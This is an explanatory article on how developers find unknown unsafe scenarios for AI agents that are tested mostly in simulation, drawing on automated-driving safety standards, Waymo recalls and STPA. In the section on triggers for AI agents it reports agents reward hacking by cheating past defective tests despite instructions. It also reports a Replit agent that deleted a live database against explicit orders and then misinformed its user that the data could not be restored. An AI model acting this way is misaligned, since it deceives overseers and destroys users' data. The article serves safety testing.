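# Finding unknown unsafe situations for AI agents when testing happens mostly in simulation

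## What an unknown unsafe situation is

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as email, code or payment systems, over many steps. Unlike a chatbot, which leaves a person to act on its text, an agent sends the message or moves the money itself, so its mistakes take effect at once. Developers therefore test an agent before they release it, mostly in simulation, on situations that somebody has thought of, recorded or generated. An unknown unsafe situation is one that testers have not identified as dangerous but in which the agent behaves dangerously. Most of the vocabulary comes from engineers of automated vehicles, who have faced the same problem for years because nobody can list everything that happens on a road.

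In this hypothetical example, a company gives an agent access to its accounts mailbox, its database of suppliers and purchase orders, and a payment tool. The agent reads each incoming email, matches any invoice to an order and pays it if the amount is under €5,000. Invoices for €5,000 or more need a manager's approval.

### Why the tests run in simulation

Nobody would test the first version of this invoice agent on the company's real bank account. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that production databases, live websites and financial interfaces cannot tolerate the trial and error of an agent in training. A test environment must also behave the same way each time, so that one laboratory can reproduce another's results. Developers also do not yet know what a new model will do with real access. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends that they first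 run it in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the working environment with imitation tools. There, an attempt to delete records or transfer money appears in the log but does no damage. The car industry makes a similar argument. *ISO 21448 SOTIF*, a summary from ASAM, an association that sets standards for vehicle testing, points out that road tests are hard to repeat and that no one could drive every possible scenario.

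Testers simulate an agent's tools, its users and the state of its environment. A simulated payment tool, for example, accepts a transfer and returns a receipt, but no money moves. Simulated users give the agent its task and answer its questions, and some tests add other people whom the agent meets during the task. The state is whatever the agent can look up or change, which for the invoice agent means the emails, the suppliers' bank details and the record of past payments. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of how models behave under pressure, divides the state into facts the agent has from the start and facts it must fetch by calling functions.

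Programmers can write such a simulator by hand, with fixed rules for how the state changes, or have a second language model generate the replies. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) describes a recent shift towards language models. Language-model simulators are quicker to set up but sometimes invent things. *OccuBench* (2026) reports one that added rooms that did not exist.

### Danger without a broken part

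In driving, the standard for this problem is ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF) (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022). It starts from the fact that a vehicle can behave dangerously although nothing in it has failed. For example, an automatic emergency brake can mistake a road sign for a car ahead and stop hard on a motorway. The camera and brakes work, and the software runs as written, but it does not recognise objects accurately enough. ISO calls such a weakness a functional insufficiency, a limit of the design or specification that can cause harm without any fault. It stays harmless until some feature of the situation activates it.

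The specification can be at fault as easily as the technology. Suppose a supplier sends the invoice agent a second copy of an unpaid bill as a reminder, and the agent pays both copies. Every tool worked, but nobody had specified that a second copy of a bill doesn't add to what is owed.

ISO excludes two related problems from this standard. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electronics and software, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers deliberate attacks on a vehicle's security. By the same distinction, a programming error that made the payment tool submit every transfer twice would be a malfunction, and a fraudster emailing a forged invoice with his own bank account on it would be an attack. Foreseeable misuse without ill intent remains in scope, such as an employee forwarding a private phone bill to the accounts mailbox.

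Accidents and attacks are harder to tell apart for agents than for cars. A supplier's genuine notice of a new bank account and a fraudster's forgery may match word for word, differing only in the sender's intent, which the agent cannot see. Much harm, however, involves no attacker. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) varied the intentions of simulated users and of the other people in its tasks, and found that seemingly benign requests still led to unsafe behaviour in 50% to 86% of tasks, depending on the model. In one such task, GPT-4o was asked for help with a program and wrote a secret access key directly into the code. These rates come from 2025 models on tasks designed to expose unsafe behaviour, so they do not estimate how often it occurs in everyday use.

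### The four areas

ISO sorts scenarios. A scenario describes how a situation unfolds, precisely enough for someone to test it. It has a starting scene followed by actions and events over time, and it can include the goals of those involved. For the invoice agent, a scenario would specify what is in the mailbox and the database at the start, what the agent has been told to do, and what arrives while it works.

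ISO classifies each scenario by whether it is known and whether it leads the system to behave hazardously. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) lists the four resulting areas by number, and the invoice agent provides an example of each.

| Area | Scenarios | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | A regular supplier sends an invoice that matches its order. The testers tried this, and the agent paid the right sum once. |
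| 2 | Known, hazardous | A supplier sends an unpaid invoice again as a reminder. In a test run, the agent paid both copies. |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | A supplier has sold its claim to a finance company, which writes that the money is now due to itself. No test contains such a letter. The agent pays the supplier, and the company still owes the debt. |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | An invoice arrives as a photograph of a crumpled printout. No test contains one, but the agent would read it correctly. |

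The work is to shrink areas 2 and 3. Once the testers have seen the double payment, the developers can make the payment tool refuse any invoice number it has already paid, which moves the reminder from area 2 to area 1. The finance company's letter is still in area 3. Discovering it only moves it to area 2, and the agent remains as dangerous as before until the developers fix the problem. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the standard is original because it openly addresses scenarios that are both unknown and unsafe.

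A repair can also make a safe scenario hazardous. Some suppliers restart their invoice numbers every January, and the repaired payment tool would now refuse a genuine bill that reuses an old number. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) draws the process as a loop, in which a change to the vehicle's functions can start a new search for dangerous scenarios. "Hazardous" therefore describes a scenario together with one version of the system. A developer who swaps the language model inside an agent has to sort scenarios into the four areas again. Even with the same model, an agent may handle a scenario well nineteen times and badly the twentieth, so for agents, area 1 holds scenarios that have gone well in all the runs tested so far.

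ISO published a preliminary version, ISO/PAS 21448, in January 2019 and the full standard in June 2022. The full standard covers all levels of driving automation and adds a chapter on monitoring vehicles after release. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, object that it offers no method for measuring how large the set of hazardous scenarios is, although it suggests sixteen ways to evaluate the remaining risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that the whole procedure assumes developers can write a complete enough specification before deployment. Such a specification is already hard to write for a car on a motorway. For an AI agent whose real task is "pay what we owe", it would have to cover commercial law and the habits of every supplier.

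### Where a system is meant to work, and what it meets there

Developers limit the problem by declaring an operational design domain, the conditions under which a system is meant to be used. For a car this might be motorways in dry weather, and for the invoice agent it might be invoices in euros, written in English, from suppliers already in the database. The boundary is never quite sharp, and Zhang and colleagues know of no method that defines such a domain completely. For example, a finance company that has bought a supplier's claim might send a letter in English about an amount in euros, but the finance company is not in the database. The developers probably never decided whether such a letter is inside the domain.

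An operational profile records how often each kind of situation occurs in actual use, whereas the design domain records only which kinds the system should be able to handle. This difference matters for reading the four areas, because their size represents the number of scenarios, not the risk, as Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) stress in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*. Risk also depends on how often a scenario occurs and how bad the harm is. If one invoice in 200 is a reminder and paying it twice costs €400, the average cost is €2 per invoice handled. If a sold claim turns up once in 20,000 invoices and costs €4,000, it adds 20 cents per invoice. The reminder therefore carries ten times the risk of the sold claim, although each is a single scenario.

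For driving, Reichenbächer and colleagues want to obtain the frequencies from the sensors of production cars. Developers of language models often leave these frequencies out. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) complain that most evaluations before release give little evidence about how often a model will misbehave. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) show how to correct for this using Claude 3 Haiku, an older model that refused similar shares of test requests about self-harm (97.8%) and hate or toxicity (95.1%). They multiplied the share it did not refuse by how common each topic is in a collection of real chatbot conversations, which gave about 1 unrefused request per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 for hate.

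### Three senses of "unknown"

Testers can fail to know a dangerous situation in quite different ways, and a search that finds one sort may be useless for another.

Sometimes the list is missing an entire kind of situation. The finance company's letter is an example of such an *unlisted kind*. Nobody on the test team had heard that a supplier can sell its invoices, so no variation of their existing tests would have produced such a letter. Automatic generation does not easily solve this problem. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), every scenario comes from a family that experts defined first. The experts wrote seven examples for each family, a language model expanded these into 100 candidates per category of risk, and filtering left 67 in each of sixteen categories, or 1,072 in all.

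In an *unlisted combination*, the testers know every factor but have never tested them together. Suppose their test suite includes corrected invoices, which arrive under a new number, and large invoices, which need a manager's approval. The agent passes both tests. Then a supplier corrects a large invoice while the original is still awaiting approval. The manager approves both, a day apart, and the agent pays both, because the check for repeated invoice numbers doesn't catch two invoices with different numbers. Zhang and colleagues, following an annex to the 2019 version of the standard, trace every unknown critical scenario in driving either to an unknown factor or to an unknown combination of known factors, such as glare, heavy rain and a car cutting in. Combinations soon become too numerous to list. Twenty features that can each be present or absent already make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples.

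The remaining sense is a *misjudged situation*, one that testers listed but labelled wrongly. The testers of the invoice agent considered pro forma invoices, preliminary documents that look like bills but ask for no payment. Every clerk knows not to pay them, so the testers marked them harmless and wrote no test. The agent pays the pro forma and later the real invoice. *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (Aven, 2015) includes a similar type of extreme surprise, events that people judged so improbable that they did not believe they would occur. Aven's experts misjudge a probability and the invoice testers misjudge a consequence, but both groups considered the situation and dismissed it. Somebody had to question the label to catch the error, because listing more scenarios would not have helped.

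Published AI safety tests rarely cover unlisted kinds of risk. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 test for risks and triggers defined in advance, and another 33 test for new instances of risks already understood. Five cover problems that are well documented elsewhere in machine learning but usually left out of safety tests. Two are designed to find risks that nobody had foreseen. These figures count kinds of risk, not single scenarios, so they are less informative about combinations, which a benchmark for a familiar risk can still reveal.

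### Unknown to whom

Whether a situation is unknown depends on the person and the time. The company's accounts clerk could have explained sold invoices in two minutes, so the finance company's letter was not an unknown situation to her. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) gives the larger example of the 1987 stock market crash, a hazard that a few people had identified but that surprised nearly everyone else. Aven defines a surprising event relative to somebody's knowledge and beliefs, and he treats what others know and we do not as a separate type, which is easy to remedy by asking them. ISO notes that an insufficiency can be known or unknown "at a given point in the system lifecycle". So "unknown" without further qualification means unknown to the people who tested the system, when they declared testing finished.

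Madala and Do, in *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles*, distinguish between what is unknown to the engineers, to the vehicle and to a machine learning model inside it. The engineers may never have imagined a pedestrian in a reflective costume, for example, but a model may still recognise objects that were not in its training data, so the car can sometimes handle a situation the engineers did not foresee. A model can also detect a pedestrian in one camera frame and lose him in the next. Madala and Do call this an "unknown known", because the model has the knowledge but fails to apply it. Aven uses the same phrase for knowledge that other people have, so it is safer to say in each case who knows what.

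Language models are especially prone to failing to apply knowledge they have. If asked what happens when a supplier sells its claim, the model inside the invoice agent would very likely answer that the debt is now payable to the buyer. But it may still pay the supplier when it has forty emails to process and the order number matches. The testers therefore can't treat a correct answer as evidence of how the agent will act, and they had no reason to ask the question anyway.

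## Triggering conditions

The invoice agent mishandles sold claims, but on most days this does no harm. The weakness matters only when a finance company's letter arrives, so a tester has to include such a letter in a test to expose it. The letter is what ISO 21448 calls a triggering condition, the feature of a scenario that activates a functional insufficiency and so leads to hazardous behaviour.

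### From trigger to harm

Adaptive cruise control is a simple example of the whole causal chain. It holds a set speed and slows for traffic, which it detects with a radar covering a narrow cone in front of the car. Suppose the cone extends 8 degrees to either side.

1. The car follows a slower one into a bend, so that the slower car, 60 metres ahead, is now off to one side. This is the triggering condition.
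2. The radar loses the slower car because its cone is too narrow for the bend, and the software treats an empty cone as an empty lane. These are the functional insufficiencies.
3. The car accelerates to its set speed, which is the hazardous behaviour.
4. It hits the slower car, which is the harm.

The trigger for the first step is a particular combination of bend radius and distance to the car ahead. On a bend of radius R, a car in the same lane at a straight-line distance d appears at an angle of arcsin(d/2R) from straight ahead. On a motorway bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, a car 60 metres away is 1.7 degrees off centre, well inside the radar's cone. On a country road with a radius of 200 metres, the angle is 8.6 degrees and the radar misses the car. Tests on gentle bends would never produce this combination.

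The last step does not always follow, because the slower car moves back towards the middle of the cone as the gap shrinks. On the country road it reappears at about 56 metres, which normally leaves plenty of room to brake. But on a hairpin with a radius of 50 metres it reappears at 14 metres, where a car doing 40 km/h can barely stop for a stationary queue.

Engineers can break the chain at any step. A wider radar removes one insufficiency. Limiting the function to motorways avoids the trigger. A rule against accelerating just after the radar loses a target prevents the hazardous behaviour, and an attentive driver may still prevent the harm.

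### The school bus recall

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. When it decides that its software has a safety defect, it reports the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. This starts a recall, which usually means a software update rather than a workshop visit. The reports are useful here because they describe how failures came about.

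American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped or began to stop for such a bus, then drove on while the lights were still flashing. The software included features to keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. While a car was yielding to a school bus, the software could classify the car as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and then move it out of the way.

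Those features had been present for some time without causing this behaviour. The problem began with a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do. Waymo deployed it widely in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a correctly waiting car as an obstruction. In the chain, the trigger was a stopped school bus that the car appeared to be blocking. The two insufficiencies were a prediction that was wrong in this situation and a specification that gave the rule against blocking priority over the duty to stay put.

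This looks like an unlisted combination. Waymo's engineers knew about stopped school buses and had written the rule about priority vehicles, but the combination became dangerous only under the new prediction method. Waymo does not report which tests the August release had passed, so this classification is an inference. If it is right, the older release would have passed a test with the same bus.

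Waymo's monitoring of cars in service picked up the first known event on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and drove on before a school bus had retracted its stop arm. Engineers identified the cause only in October, while investigating why cars were passing buses more often. By then outsiders had noticed too. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of media reports, according to its *ODI Resume* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo to ask whether it had done so.

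Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November so that its software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. On 2 December, it decided to file a recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

Five of the 19 violations in Austin happened after Waymo had told the school district about a software update, according to The Robot Report. The National Transportation Safety Board is examining further incidents there in January 2026. On 6 November 2026, the regulator, NHTSA, began to investigate whether the repair had worked, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents happened after the repair, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has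 received no school bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

The repair could have made incidents much rarer even if most of those in the regulator's count came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, whereas the period after the repair had lasted almost a year. The incidents after the repair do show that the behaviour had not disappeared. Waymo may have repaired the right insufficiency incompletely, or a second insufficiency with a different trigger may make a car pass a school bus in the same way. A test that checks only whether the original trigger still causes the behaviour would miss the second insufficiency. NHTSA has not yet established the causes.

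### Floods, closed lanes and hand signals

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) explains that the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The insufficiency was therefore in the car's response to the water rather than in its sensors.

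Waymo had no new software ready that day, so it narrowed the cars' operational design domain, which sets where and when they may drive. It used weather controls and altered maps to keep them away from faster roads at risk of flooding. NHTSA acknowledged the recall while the final remedy was still under development and required an amended report describing that remedy. Such a restriction can take effect within hours because nobody has to repair the insufficiency first, but it requires a warning that the trigger is near. Forecasts and maps can often provide that warning for floods. The invoice agent would have no equivalent, because a filter would have to recognise letters about sold claims before it could set them aside, and recognising them is much of what the agent fails to do.

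The flood is closest to a misjudged situation. Waymo's software could detect floods, so the company had evidently thought of them, and it had apparently judged that slowing down was enough. But the filing limits the defect to higher-speed roads, so Waymo may never have tested that response at such speeds, which would make the case an unlisted combination of flood and speed. The recall covers software dating back to March 2022, so the weakness may have gone unnoticed for four years until one car drove into the water.

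Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026, in which cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed freeway lane. Waymo gives two causes, either or both of which may apply: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second cause resembles the school bus case, in which a sensible rule also took priority over a more important one, and it suggests an unlisted combination of cones and some other hazard. The first is closer to a misjudged situation, since Waymo presumably expected its cars to recognise a closed ramp when it let them onto freeways.

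Twelve of those thirteen events fell on two days, five in Phoenix on 19 April and the seven in the Bay Area. Human drivers make different mistakes, but every car in this fleet runs similar software, so a trigger that affects one car is likely to affect others. Likewise, a trigger that affects one copy of an AI agent is likely to affect other copies.

In June, Waymo sent out a software update that improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car whenever it might be inside one. The cars returned to the freeways on 25 June, but between 1 October and 6 November they entered closed lanes another eight times. On 6 November Waymo updated the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but within days three more drove into coned-off lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). California then banned the cars from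 its freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway driving nationwide. The resulting recall covers 4,488 vehicles and had no final remedy at the end of November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

By October, closed freeway lanes were a known hazard in general, because Waymo had recalled its cars over construction zones in July. At most, it was unknown which closures the repaired software would still get wrong. A developer who describes a trigger too narrowly will also repair it too narrowly, and will then count a partly solved problem as solved.

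In the same weeks, a Waymo tried to overtake a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave slowly across all lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. Waymo's engineers may not have had rolling roadblocks on their list, but whether they did is not public. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that he had never heard of them before he moved to California, but when he first met one, he slowed down and stayed behind the police. A person can handle an unfamiliar kind of situation by guessing what the others are trying to do.

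The other recall of November 2026 concerned intersections where police direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions, then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer and a collision followed. Driving engineers are familiar with hand signals and blocked views, so the unlisted condition was probably the combination of the two. Waymo completed the update on 6 November, before filing the recall.

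All of these failures were found on public roads, partly because the source is recall filings, and a failure that Waymo finds in simulation never becomes a recall. The filings therefore don't show how many triggers its tests caught. They also don't contradict the company's claim, reported by Rivers, that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, since a system can be safer than people on average and still fail repeatedly in a few rare situations.

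### Finding triggers by analysis

Analysts can find some triggers on paper, before anyone runs a test. One method is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and described in Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018). It treats an accident as a failure of control, in which something that should keep a process within safe limits gives the wrong command, or the right one at the wrong time. The method has four steps, and the invoice agent is small enough to illustrate them all.

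The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. The company could lose money by paying bills it does not owe, or incur fees and lawsuits by failing to pay its debts. One hazard is therefore a payment that does not settle a real debt, and another is a debt that stays unpaid after its due date.

The next step is to draw a diagram of who controls what. The manager approves or rejects large invoices, the agent operates the payment tool, and the tool sends instructions to the bank. The agent gets information back as receipts, database records and emails. Every controller acts on a picture of the process it controls, and the agent's picture consists mainly of the text it has retrieved about the debt.

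In the third step, the analyst asks how each command could be unsafe. STPA lists four possibilities, shown here for the command to pay an invoice.

| How the command can be unsafe | Examples for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| The agent gives it when it should not. | The supplier has sold its claim, the document is a pro forma, or the company has already paid. |
| The agent does not give it when it should. | A genuine bill reuses an old number, and the agent takes it for a repeat. |
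| The agent gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order. | The agent pays a large invoice before the manager has approved it. |
| The command lasts too long or stops too soon. | A monthly payment continues after the contract has ended. |

The last step is to find out why a controller would give an unsafe command. The agent might pay a supplier that is no longer owed the money because the database records who delivered the goods but has no field for who now owns the debt. An email might contain that information, but the agent takes the payee from the database. The trigger is therefore any event that changes the creditor without changing the database. Examples are the sale of a claim, a court order that redirects the debt to the supplier's own creditors, and an insolvency in which an administrator collects the money. An analyst who started from one letter now has three situations to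 test and a possible repair, which is to add the missing field and require the agent to check it.

The method still depends on somebody's knowledge. An analyst who had not heard of sold claims might have left them out of the table. But "When would it be wrong to pay the company that delivered the goods?" is a much narrower question than "What could go wrong?", and the accounts clerk could answer it immediately. STPA can help with unlisted kinds by showing the analyst what to ask and whom to ask.

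The analysis could also have pointed towards the school bus failure. The command to drive on beside a stopped school bus is plainly unsafe, and the agent might give it because it wrongly concludes that the car is blocking the bus. This reason is easy to see in hindsight, but in a system with thousands of interacting rules, the fourth step produces far more possible reasons than engineers can follow up, and every new release changes them. The analysis also gives no frequencies, and engineers have to run a test to find out whether the agent will actually make the mistake.

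### Triggers for AI agents

Something other than the task or the person who set it can trigger an agent's unsafe behavior. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied whether agents copy one another's reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each new round. The programming exercises included a defective automated test. The instructions told the agents not to circumvent the test, and they could report the problem instead, according to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #4* (2026).

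The agents worked in teams with a shared record of submissions, and Vaid varied what the record contained. In one experiment, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that had passed as accepted work, compared with 4% of those who saw only legitimate work. In other experiments that changed only the label on the cheat, nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted, and most copied one labelled as rejected. When an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat, 34% of agents (59 of 172) still cheated.

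The effect lasted beyond the first task. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record. When Vaid connected 256 agents in networks, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Newsroom America reports that after Vaid planted one violation, the share of cheats in the larger networks rose from 11% to 30% over successive rounds, although warnings from rule-following agents limited the spread.

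In this causal chain, the trigger is an entry in a shared log. The hazardous behaviour is submitting work that passes the check without solving the problem, and the harm would be faulty software in use. The insufficiency appears to be the agents' tendency to infer what is allowed from what others have done, even when this contradicts a written instruction. A developer who tested these agents one at a time would have seen little cheating, so this counts as an unlisted combination of two familiar conditions, a flawed test and a teammate. The same behaviour has other triggers. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before the log contained anything to copy.

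Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the percentages do not estimate how often agents cheat at work. The results also differed between models. According to Newsroom America, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and noticed in all of them that the test was defective.

A smaller experiment had the opposite result. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, planted an approved cheat in a code repository and ran Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on it 200 times. The agent never copied or removed the cheat. Mawer suggests that cheating spreads through the rules for accepting work rather than through the code itself. If so, seeing a cheat doesn't trigger cheating unless the agent also sees some sign that cheating will be rewarded. But Mawer tested only one product, and Vaid found large differences between models, so the choice of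 model could also explain the result. Testing the same models on both kinds of cheat could settle the question.

A similar incident happened outside the laboratory. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, wrote on X that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database. The database held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without his permission. According to the agent, it ran the destructive command after some database queries came back empty. The agent also wrongly told him that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it.

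The empty query results may have been the trigger, but the evidence for this is weak. The agent wrote that it had "panicked", but a language model's explanation of its own behaviour may not match the actual cause. The insufficiency in the surrounding system is much clearer. The agent had permission to alter the live database, and the ban on changes existed only as an instruction in a conversation. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said publicly that such a deletion should never be possible and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Any software engineer could have identified the danger of deleting live data, so the case is best described as a misjudged situation, in which people relied on an instruction as if it technically prevented changes.

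### A model without a parts list

The second step of the causal chain seems to fit agents less well. A radar has a specified field of view, so an engineer can calculate on which bends it will lose track of a car. A language model has no component with a specification for understanding sold claims or resisting a teammate's example. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set in training, and no engineer can work out from them which letter or log entry will cause a failure. If nobody can list the insufficiencies, it is hard to see how anybody could work out what triggers them.

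Cars share some of this problem because they also use learned models to recognise objects. More importantly, the language model is only one part of the agent, and the agent's tools, permissions and instructions have specifications that can be analysed. STPA only requires engineers to know that the model could give an unsafe command, not why, and then to ask what would stop the command from taking effect. A payment tool that refuses invoice numbers it has already paid will block a second payment, whatever led the model to request it. Separate databases would have protected Lemkin's records in the same way.

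This works best when the agent has a few narrow tools. The invoice agent has one dangerous command, and the table above covers it reasonably well. A coding agent that can run any command on a computer has no short list of dangerous commands, and asking when "run a command" would be unsafe is too broad to identify specific conditions. Permissions also don't help when the harmful action looks exactly like a proper one. The invoice agent is meant to make payments like €4,000 to a known supplier against a matching order. Only the meaning of a letter makes this payment wrong, and a tool that checks payees against the database would approve it.

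For failures of that sort, developers have to discover the model's insufficiencies by experiment, either by hand or with automated search. Vaid's figure of 94%, for example, could not have been calculated from the design of the models. Now that the pattern is known, a developer can test any team of agents for it by putting an accepted cheat into their shared record. A list compiled this way will always be incomplete, and it goes out of date faster than a radar's data sheet because a new model may lack the old weaknesses and have others.

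## Scenario databases

Once testers know about a trigger such as the finance company's letter, they can store it as a scenario and run it on every later version of the agent. Driving engineers have been building databases of such scenarios for years, some with hundreds of thousands of entries.

### Four levels of description

Engineers describe a scenario at four levels. A functional scenario is a description in ordinary words. An abstract scenario expresses the same events formally, mostly as relations such as which car is ahead of which, so that a computer can process it. A logical scenario adds parameters with ranges, and a concrete scenario fixes a value for each parameter so that a simulator can run it. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) omits the abstract level and illustrates the other three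 with a car's speed, which is "high" in the functional scenario, 10 to 20 metres per second in the logical one and 15 in the concrete one.

The driving example in this table comes from ASAM's *Workflows for safety engineers*, with invented numbers.

| Level | Driving | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | On a motorway, another car overtakes, pulls in close ahead and brakes hard. | A finance company writes that it has bought a supplier's claim. Then the supplier's invoice arrives. |
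| Abstract | Two lanes run in the same direction. Car B starts behind car A, passes it on the left, moves into A's lane and then brakes. | Company F is not in the database. Its letter says that F now owns the debt to supplier S. The agent reads the letter before it reads the invoice from S. |
| Logical | A drives at 80–130 km/h. B pulls in 5–40 metres ahead and brakes at 2–8 m/s². | The invoice is for €50–€4,999. The agent reads 0–50 other emails in between. The letter follows one of 20 templates. |
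| Concrete | 110 km/h, 12 metres, 6 m/s². | €4,000, 38 emails, template 7 with every name and date filled in. |

The logical level works less well for agents than for cars. A car that copes with speeds of 100 and 110 km/h will probably cope with 105. The texts of two letters have no such midpoint, so the tester has to list templates or have a language model write new ones, and cannot easily tell whether twenty templates differ in ways that matter to the agent.

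The size of a database can be a misleading measure of its variety, because one logical scenario can produce many concrete ones. Ten values for each of three parameters produce 1,000. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) describes an experiment with more than 200,000 scenarios, all from one set of drone recordings of German motorways and all in just 10 categories.

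### Where driving scenarios come from

Crash records are an obvious source of scenarios. Researchers have sorted accidents into types, which can serve as a catalogue of tests (Schuldes, Glasmacher and Eckstein, 2024, *scenario.center*). These situations are dangerous, but mostly for human drivers, so the records can miss mistakes that people rarely make, such as driving off from a stopped school bus because they think they are blocking it.

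Recorded traffic also includes ordinary driving. Software cuts long recordings into short pieces, each from the point of view of one car, and searches them for events such as lane changes. Birkemeyer and colleagues found that methods based on such data were the most common in the 159 papers they reviewed. Other methods searched for dangerous parameter values, combined stored elements, relied on experts or drew values at random.

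Experts can also start from a suspected weakness. In ASAM's procedure, they first write a "stub", which covers only the moment before the supposed hazard and the relevant actors. They then remove incidental conditions, for example by asking whether the overtaking car could also be a truck or a motorcycle. Next they add weather and roadside objects, and find out which parameters affect the result. The University of Warwick also has an online tool that lets the public design road scenarios from personal experience.

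A simulator can run a scenario only if the scenario is written in a language the simulator can read. ASAM OpenSCENARIO describes what the actors do and when, and a companion standard, OpenDRIVE, describes the road. OpenSCENARIO has an XML version, which suits concrete scenarios, and a version closer to a programming language, which can also express abstract and logical ones. Scenic, a language from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, represents a scenario as a probability distribution. An engineer might write that a car is 5 to 40 metres ahead and add conditions that must hold. Each run of the program then draws a new concrete scenario.

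A file can follow all the rules of such a language and still make no sense. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is easy to write a valid OpenSCENARIO file in which two vehicles drive through each other.

Recordings have a different problem, because the car under test may not do what the recorded car did. If it brakes where the recorded car kept going, the car behind follows its recorded path and hits it, although a real driver would have slowed down. Schuldes and colleagues therefore let a driver model take over the other cars when such a conflict arises. Agent logs have the same problem, since they contain no user reply to a question that the original agent never asked.

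### Three driving projects

PEGASUS, a German research project that ended in 2019, popularised scenario databases. It described traffic with one common set of parameters, but covered only motorways and safety-relevant interactions with other road users.

Safety Pool, which the University of Warwick set up with the company Deepen AI, also covers cities. It had more than 250,000 scenarios and 500 enrolled organisations by early 2023, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International (2023), and no newer count seems to be public. Organisations earn credits by submitting scenarios and spend them on access to others. Each submission gets a score for its validity and for how much it differs from the rest, so repeated copies of the same lane change should earn little. According to Schuldes and colleagues, Safety Pool stores functional and logical scenarios, which users can search by tag and export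 to OpenSCENARIO. But it could not merge the parameter ranges of two scenarios of the same type, such as two left turns, which makes it harder to see which left turns the database covers.

SUNRISE, a European project that finished in August 2025, linked existing databases. Its platform lets a user search many external collections at once and assign the results to a simulator, a test track or a mixture of the two, according to CORDIS, the EU's research information service. The number of scenarios available depends on which databases are connected. The EU expects later projects to keep using this linking layer, according to a funding call for 2026.

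### When a database seems full

Builders judge how complete a scenario database is by tracking how often new recordings add a type of scenario it lacks, because they can't compare it with everything that happens on the road. If the first thousand recordings add 40 types and the tenth thousand adds none, the database looks nearly complete.

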